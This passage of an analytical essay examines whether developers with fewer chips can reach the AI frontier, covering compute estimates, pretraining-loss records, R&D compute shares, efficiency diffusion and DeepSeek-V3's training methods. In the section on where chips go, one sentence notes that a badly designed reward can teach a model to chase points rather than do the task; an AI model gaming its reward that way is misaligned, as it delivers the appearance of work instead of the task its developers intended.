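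"Most" also allows for exceptions, which may include the best models. Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong commenter who revised an earlier compute estimate after the disclosure, thinks the statement is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. On this reading, the models below the threshold are Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. Nesov also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos, in which case making it took more compute than its own run used.

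Nesov's guesses also give a rough idea of how much compute it would now take to reach a fixed level of capability. If Fable 5, which came out in June, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available after its pretraining cut the compute needed to about a third, matching it today would still take about 10^26 FLOP. A developer without access to Nvidia's newest chips might manage that, but a university could not. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big pretraining run, planned for January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would mean that Anthropic plans to use more compute even as methods improve.

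Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI is probably better evidence for a shortcut than the figure of 10^26. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion that year, according to the draft share prospectus that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. Yet on Anthropic's capability index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and Opus 5.5 scores 177.4, against 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison favours Claude a little, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in the public ones.

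Anthropic caught up with its rival on less than half the budget. That handicap is much smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold one people usually have in mind when they ask about a shortcut, and Anthropic could also buy or rent the best chips on the market.

### Two records of falling loss

OpenAI had published a record of its own two weeks earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that laboratories track progress by how well their models predict text before any later training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss discussed in the previous section. For a test text of n tokens,

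log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, though the change in probability may seem small.

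Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four- to tenfold.

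The standard formulas for loss predict that if compute grows at a steady rate, the loss will fall by less each year, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed percentage of the loss that remains above the minimum, as in the curves from the previous section. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires better methods, a sudden jump in compute, or both.

OpenAI's record is not enough to tell which it was. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that the jump mostly fits what outsiders already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research all at once and used the computing power it had meanwhile acquired for several larger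 runs. If so, the steep part of the line was a one-off recovery.

Older evidence supports part of that account. In its September 2025 analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI observed that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Companies were still building data centres quickly, so their computing power grew relative to the size of their training runs.

Anthropic's loss figures appear to show a smaller acceleration. They come from different text than OpenAI's, so the losses can't be compared directly, but their rates of change can. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for Anthropic's best unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. A real acceleration seems likely, but much of the sevenfold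 figure may be due to OpenAI's particular history.

One detail in Anthropic's record does point to better methods. Opus 5.5, released in September, had a loss of 0.243, lower than that of the larger Fable model from June. Nesov takes this as a sign that Anthropic had used the methods behind the new threefold gain to train Opus 5.5.

The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published scores may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small.

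### What loss leaves out

For nearly three years, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, although it was far more capable. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining, most importantly reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this by scoring models from both companies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one number.

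| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points lower. A limit based on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

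Epoch AI estimated that the additional training behind o1 and o3 took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the models they started from. It also estimated in 2025 that the new reasoning techniques allowed a developer to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to refine by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on refinement.

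OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5's. That saving would help a developer short of chips, but it did not reduce the number of chips OpenAI needed. The company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Getting new reinforcement learning techniques to work takes a lot of testing, and Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time or compute for experiments to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

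Reinforcement learning also ties up more chips than its operation count implies. The model has to attempt each task, often at length, before it can learn from the result. It generates each attempt one token at a time, which leaves processors waiting for memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning in its cost estimates, with still lower figures for the latter in an appendix.

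Low utilisation can greatly increase the number of chips a run needs. The earlier worked example assumed 40% utilisation throughout a 10^26 FLOP run. If half of the operations went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would need about 81,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 32,500. That split is invented, but it shows why two runs below 10^26 FLOP may need very different numbers of chips.

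### Where the rest of the chips go

Researchers usually test a new method in small models first, where a test costs little. If it works, they try it in larger ones, because many ideas stop helping as models grow. Before the final run, the company does trial runs to check that nothing breaks at full size. It also uses chips to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by models, and to train models that it never releases. Reinforcement learning needs its own tests. Anthropic runs thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach the model to chase points instead of doing the task. After the final run, the company needs chips to run the model for users.

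Few companies say how they divide their compute among these uses. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, used an earlier estimate of OpenAI's spending and took figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock market listing documents. They then estimated the cost of the final training runs for each company's released models.

| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
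|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three companies spent less than a quarter of the money on the final runs. OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024, so the final runs made up roughly 7% of its total computing bill.

These shares are approximate. OpenAI's figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so part of the year was a projection. The $5 billion also assumes that the company spreads its research computing costs over two years. Without that adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the final runs' share about 12%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's run, the share falls to 12.2%, close to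 the other two. The figures also measure spending, not computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results, so the final runs' share of all operations would be higher. But spending is the better guide for a developer short of chips, because a chip that sits idle during an experiment is still unavailable for other work.

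More direct figures may become common. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown far beyond the cost of a single large training run. Josh You reports for Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Training a 10^26 FLOP model on 32,500 H100s for 90 days takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That quarter's spending would therefore pay for about 70 such runs.

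Much of the money goes on serving customers, who brought in $16.8 billion of revenue that quarter. A developer that only wants to build a powerful model doesn't have that expense. But even if serving customers accounted for nine tenths of the bill, the remaining $1 billion would pay for seven runs. Anthropic also wants more capacity. Its draft prospectus, as Parekh describes it, lists commitments that could reach $750 billion over the coming years and mentions that the company asked its main cloud suppliers for more than they were willing to provide.

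Serving users also affects the training run. A smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, so developers often choose a small model and train it on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends. Training then takes more compute than it would for a larger model of the same ability, but the developer needs fewer chips afterwards. Patel and Han write that frontier models may be trained on up to 100 times as much data as the recipe suggests, to save compute in both reinforcement learning and deployment. A developer with few customers could skip some of that extra pretraining, but it would then have a bigger model to run during reinforcement learning, where slow memory is the greatest handicap.

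### Whether discovery needs many chips

If experiments take most of a laboratory's research compute, a developer with few chips ought to discover less. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested this on past discoveries in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models that served only as comparisons. Barnett also recorded the combined theoretical speed of the chips used.

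Some of the most important methods in use today took very little compute to develop. The last column of the table converts Barnett's totals into time on a single H100 at 40% utilisation.

| Innovation | Total operations (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware (trillion operations/s) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 | 6 hours |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | 28 hours |
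| RMSNorm (a simpler normalization step) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 18 days |
| ZeRO (divides a model's training data in memory among chips) | negligible | 50,000 | – |

One H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in little more than a day, yet the transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. A very valuable discovery can therefore take little compute to make. But the transformer's full value appeared only in much larger runs, because the efficiency gain grows with scale.

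Nine of the 36 innovations used hardly any operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that the answer is unchanged. But the researchers needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s to test whether ZeRO worked across many chips.

Barnett then found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if they had been limited to either eight H100s or the number of operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that compute limits alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that US export controls are unlikely to do so in rival countries.

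The other half needed more, and the requirements are rising. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the total grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, running for about a month at 40% utilisation.

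A thousand H100s is a lot for a university but not for a large Chinese company. On Barnett's figures, chip restrictions would have to be much tighter than they are to prevent such a company from making any one discovery, but they could still limit how many it makes. The papers describe the experiments that the researchers chose to publish and leave out most of the failures, so Barnett treats the totals as a lower limit on the compute used. If a laboratory has to try 20 ideas of this size to find a good one, it will need 20 months with 1,000 chips but only one month with 20,000.

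Proving that a method works at full scale takes extra compute too, and is often done in later papers that Barnett did not count. The study does not cover reinforcement learning or the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Patel and Han think research on model design helped most by making it possible to use more compute, for instance by keeping big models from running out of memory. A researcher with eight chips may never encounter such problems.

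In other respects, the study may overstate how much compute discovery requires. The researchers had no particular reason to save compute, and Barnett expects people working under a limit to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different methods, such as ones that work best in small runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that additional research labour, much of it done by AI systems, has already about doubled the pace of progress at the leading laboratories without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the view that experiments are a severe bottleneck on research, but says they may still become one later. The estimate is weaker evidence about a developer short of chips, because these laboratories were expanding their compute several-fold a year while they added the labour.

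### What a developer with fewer chips would still need

These findings weaken the doubters' case where it relies on the size of the final run. A developer can produce a model near the frontier with less than Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and having a modest cluster does not mean a developer is years behind. The doubters can still argue from a laboratory's total compute, since the companies with the cheapest runs keep buying as many chips as they can.

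At the 40% utilisation used in the earlier examples, a developer with the equivalent of 50,000 H100s could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about two months if it stopped all other work. If it gave final runs roughly a tenth of its compute, as OpenAI did in 2024, the same run would take about 19 months. At MiniMax's share, it would take eight and a half months. The more exploring the developer has to do for itself, the longer the run takes.

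The large share of spending that goes on experiments therefore makes the frontier expensive to advance, which favours whoever has the most chips. But it also means that most of the leader's money goes on finding out what works, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns this could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. If followers were saving money this way, they expected them to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax did and Z.ai did not, and the data cover only three companies, too few to settle the question. A developer that saves this way also has to wait for the leader's results to reach it, and by then the leader may have advanced further.

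## Who gains when training becomes more efficient

A better training method usually reaches developers with many chips as well as those with few. People who doubt that a shortcut is coming therefore argue that efficiency cannot close a gap in chips, because the leader also gets more out of every chip. The argument holds only if both sides can use the method equally well and extra compute remains useful to the leader.

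### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the argument in a short formal model. A developer spends i dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations b the money buys, and the developer's methods determine what performance p those operations produce:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

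Both functions rise over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. As a result, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to methods that learn from less data.

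The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues mention that training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a leader has no reason to stop at the old level of performance. Suppose the leader can spend 10^26 FLOP on a training run and a follower 10^25, and both adopt a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold. The follower can now train the leader's old model, but the leader can train one that would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten.

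The table gives this case and some variants, with effective compute measured relative to the old method.

| Who gains | Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10 |
| Both, tenfold | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10 |
| Both, but the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute | 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 20 |
| Only the leader, tenfold | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100 |
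| Only the follower, tenfold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| Only the follower, twofold, from better use of weak chips | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 |

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, then relax this assumption because leaders have increased their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the leader's compute quadruples and the follower's stays the same while a tenfold efficiency gain spreads, the ratio between them rises from 10 to 40.

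With the scale-dependent gain, the ratio of 20 overstates the follower's shortage of chips. The follower could still match the leader with ten times its present compute, as with the switch to transformers. If a gain favours small runs, as data filtering may, the ratio falls below ten.

A follower with too few chips may also test a valuable method and discard it, because the gains from some methods depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may look unimpressive in small experiments and might even make a small model worse.

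### Secret methods

In the example, a follower catches up with the leader if it alone has a method that is ten times as efficient. If it keeps the method secret for a year and its compute grows as fast as the leader's, it can match the frontier for that year, which is long enough for a 90-day training run. If its compute stays the same while the leader's grows at the historical rate of about 4.2-fold a year, the follower will be about 4.2 times behind by the end of the year, and about 42 times behind once the leader learns the method. To stay at the frontier, the follower would have to keep finding large improvements that the leader doesn't have.

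Pilz and colleagues expect secrecy to favour the leader more often, because companies with a lot of compute can also hire more of the best researchers. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If methods become six times as efficient each year and the follower learns of them six months late, the leader's methods are always about 2.4 times as efficient as the follower's. A tenfold gap in compute then becomes a 24-fold gap in effective compute.

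In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much developers' private knowledge improves their models. They used a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of training compute, release period and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have over the period. Differences between developers were sometimes larger. Microsoft's models performed as if they had used about 60 times as much compute as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's as if they had used 2.3 times as much.

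A 60-fold advantage would outweigh the tenfold gap in the example, but it may not all come from better methods. Mertens and colleagues count the use of larger models as teachers among a developer's private advantages, and the regression leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Their evidence for private advantages is also strongest among small models. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are so uncertain that both companies may have had no advantage over small developers.

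Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute, and they conclude that developers without enough of it are likely to fall behind at the frontier. That share depends partly on doubtful inputs. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times the estimate for Astra, which OpenAI described as its largest run ever. With that figure, their fitted slope implies that extra compute explains more than all of the improvement from the best early model to GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much, extra compute would explain about 85% of the improvement and would still be the main cause. They also repeated the analysis without the most speculative compute estimates, and scale remained the main source of improvement at the frontier.

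The study found a strong access effect below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and private methods contributed about equally to this drop.

### When extra compute stops helping

Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which further improvement has little value. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. If a task needs no more than 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, the shared tenfold efficiency gain brings the follower to the ceiling, and the leader gets no further benefit from having 10^27.

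Pretraining loss levels off gradually. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used a published scaling formula,

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

A developer training with 10^25 FLOP reaches a loss 0.143 above 1.7, and one training with 10^26 FLOP reaches a loss 0.100 above it. If both become ten times more efficient, these figures fall to 0.100 and 0.070. The gap between the two developers shrinks from 0.043 to 0.030, and each further tenfold gain removes 30% of what remains.

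They then assume that the leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year while a follower with the same starting budget never increases its own. For both, algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware improves 1.4-fold. With these numbers, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years because the leader is adding compute, then narrows as both approach the minimum loss. After ten years the leader uses more than 300,000 times as much compute as the follower, but the gap is less than half its peak. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years.

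A small gap in loss may still matter a great deal. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson concede that their result is less certain for models that learn from reinforcement or from their own synthetic data, where there is no fixed body of human text to learn. Their follow-up with other researchers, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. On any measure with an upper limit, the two developers eventually converge. On a measure without one, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. That is extremely slow growth, since going from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP raises log log C by just 0.69, using natural logs.

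The same improvement can narrow the gap on one measure and widen it on another. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model with a small probability ε of making a mistake at each step can complete tasks of about 0.69/ε steps half the time. Suppose also that the follower's model starts with an error rate of 1%, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the error rate by 30%, just as it cuts the loss in the formula above.

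| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the shared gain | 1% | 0.7% | 0.3 points |
| Error rate after it | 0.7% | 0.49% | 0.21 points |
| Task length before the gain | 69 steps | 99 steps | 30 steps |
| Task length after it | 99 steps | 141 steps | 42 steps |

A customer who needs short tasks done reliably will eventually see little difference between the models, while one who wants to hand over long projects will see a growing difference. Where developers compete directly, even a tiny advantage can decide who wins. Pilz and colleagues cite trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the profit, and lawyers trying to defeat each other's arguments.

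### Whether efficiency reduces demand for chips

Better methods could still narrow the gap if leaders responded by buying fewer chips. Many commentators predicted that they would in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with unusually little compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argued the opposite. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, even though the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance had been falling about threefold a year.

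This is good evidence that efficiency doesn't automatically reduce spending, though it can't show how much developers would have spent without the better methods. Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect spending to rise. The performance effect makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model. Cheaper AI services also attract customers, especially if those services can replace more expensive alternatives such as human labour.

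Others appealed to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource makes it so much cheaper to use that total consumption rises. Epoch AI is wary of the comparison, because efficiency usually reduces total energy use today, and the outcome differs from market to market. What matters is how strongly demand responds to price. If a method cuts both the compute behind each answer and its price tenfold, and the number of answers people buy rises by a factor of 10^e, then

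new total compute ÷ old total compute = 10^(e − 1)

The exponent e is the price elasticity of demand. Total compute falls to about a third at e = 0.5, stays the same at e = 1, and roughly triples at e = 1.5. The Jevons paradox, in which total compute rises, occurs only when e is above 1.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities just above 1 for language models, which would leave little room for the Jevons paradox. More recent figures are mixed. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp increased their token use 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold. But *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that spending has flattened on OpenRouter, where developers buy access to many models. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) finds that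 Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years earlier, but that prices have fallen almost as fast.

None of these figures isolates the effect of price, since models also improved and companies found new uses for them. The figures also concern the use of models, which affects training only through the revenue that pays for chips. If that revenue stopped growing, leaders might stop expanding their training runs and followers could catch up in compute. Epoch AI acknowledges a precedent in computing, whose share of the economy rose to about 1% in 2000 and then declined, although computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects AI to be different if it can do most human work, because wages make up about 60% of the US economy and computing hardware only about 0.6%.

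Supporters of chip restrictions often take the increase in demand for granted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) compares the new methods to a trick that lets Henry Ford's cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, which it says would make oil reserves more valuable. That follows only if people then drive more than ten times as far. Epoch AI, by contrast, cites fuel economy as an improvement that mostly saves money without raising total use. The argument about AI is stronger without the analogy, because AI developers have kept increasing their compute as their methods improved. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* predicts that DeepSeek's rivals will adopt its techniques and build bigger models rather than cut their budgets.

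### Improvements that help only the follower

A method that solves a problem only the follower has may not help the leader. Suppose the follower's chips match the H100's speed but have half its memory bandwidth. A training step that does 300 operations per byte keeps an H100 fully busy but leaves the follower's chips idle half the time. If a new method moves half as many bytes, the follower's chips do twice as much work, while the leader's do no more. This is the last case in the first table, where the ratio falls from 10 to 5.

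Further savings of this kind wouldn't help, because the follower's chips are now fully used. Such methods can make up for slow memory, but not for a shortage of chips. They also usually help both sides. FlashAttention speeds up training on leading GPUs too, and reinforcement learning leaves even the best chips waiting for memory.

The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that export controls forced DeepSeek to find ways around its hardware's weaknesses, but argues that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off without 90% of their computing resources. This is a fair answer to the claim that scarcity is an advantage overall, but scarcity could still lead researchers to methods that richer laboratories have overlooked. Those methods would help the follower until the leader copied them.

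Epoch AI describes distillation as having mostly an access effect, meaning that it helps a follower approach a stronger existing model but does much less to help the leader build a better one. DeepSeek's changes to its model's design, by contrast, should also improve the largest training runs.

### Abilities that matter at a fixed level

The leader's advantage is little comfort if the concern is that a follower will gain a particular dangerous ability. Suppose that an ability requires 10^27 FLOP with present methods, that efficiency improves sixfold a year for everyone, and that nobody's compute grows. The leader, with 10^26 FLOP, gets there in about 15 months, the follower in about two and a half years, and a small group with 10^22 FLOP in about six and a half years. The time between any two of them is

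delay in years = ln(ratio of their compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

With a tenfold gap between leader and follower, the world therefore has about 15 months to prepare, or about five years at the slower rate that Patel and Han measured. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on compute delay a rival from gaining abilities of this kind but do not stop it permanently.

Some dangerous abilities may need little compute in the first place. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 FLOP, or roughly three days on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Hampton also warns that small specialised models may already pose such risks.

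Pilz and colleagues suggest using the delay to build defences, since leaders will usually discover a dangerous ability first. A leader could use its model to find and fix software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models, and could run many more copies than they can. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In a later version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) add that the leader's advantage is greatest against individuals and smaller against well-resourced opponents such as authoritarian states, which can train models much closer to the frontier.

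## What developers with fewer chips have achieved

Chinese laboratories come closest to testing whether a developer can match the frontier with far fewer chips. They have excellent researchers but much less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The test is imperfect because the leading Chinese laboratories still seem to use Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, and they can learn from the American models they are trying to match.

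### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade, set up DeepSeek in 2023. By mid-2022 the fund had bought more than 10,000 A100s, then the best AI chips in the world. Only four other companies in China had that many, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. US export controls on these chips began in October 2022, so DeepSeek started with chips that it could not have bought later.

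In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to satisfy the first US export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training cost, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
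|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total covers only the final run. DeepSeek acknowledged that it leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. Presumably it also leaves out the development of a separate reasoning model used as a teacher in V3's later training. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy that CSIS cites, estimated from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That spending is about 290 times the quoted cost of V3, and the final run would have used about 4% of those chips. The estimate may be too high, and 30,000 of the chips were H20s, which are much slower. But the 10,000 A100s alone would have allowed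 many experiments.

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 still used only about an eighth as many GPUs as Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3 405B, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

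### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all of the model's parameters. In most layers of V3, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small networks called experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. A component called the router compares each token's internal representation with a learned vector for each expert and picks the eight experts with the highest scores. The layer then computes

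output = input + shared expert's output + Σ (weight × output) over the eight chosen experts

where the weights come from the router's scores. V3 therefore stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the usual rule, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters every time would have taken 18 times as much. The true gain in efficiency is smaller than 18-fold, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters would also have been better.

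Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but increases the demands on memory and on the links between chips. All 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters still have to be held in memory, and at the standard 16 bytes each they would fill about 134 chips. Tokens also have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back in each mixture-of-experts layer, which was a serious problem on the H800 because its links are slow.

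DeepSeek's engineers dealt with it by overlapping communication with calculation. Suppose that a layer needs 10 milliseconds of calculation and 8 of communication. A chip that does one after the other takes 18 milliseconds. If it calculates on one batch of tokens while sending another, it takes only about 10. The trick works fully as long as communication takes no longer than calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next major model, states the condition as

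chip speed ÷ link bandwidth ≤ operations per token ÷ bytes sent per token

For the larger V4 model, the right-hand side is 6,144 operations per byte. An H100-class chip doing about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second would therefore need links of about 320 GB/s, and faster links would not help further. Links inside a server can exceed that speed, but networks between servers are often slower. Good software can thus offset much of the damage from slow links, which is a problem for a policy that relied partly on limiting link speed.

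DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the data a chip has to move for those numbers and lets it do up to twice as many operations a second, but it makes the arithmetic less precise. V3's 8-bit format has only eight values from 1 up to (but not including) 2, so rounding can change a number by about 6%, and very small numbers become zero. To limit these errors, the engineers rescaled the numbers in small blocks to fit the format's range and kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision. DeepSeek described V3 as the first demonstration that training with 8-bit numbers works in an extremely large model.

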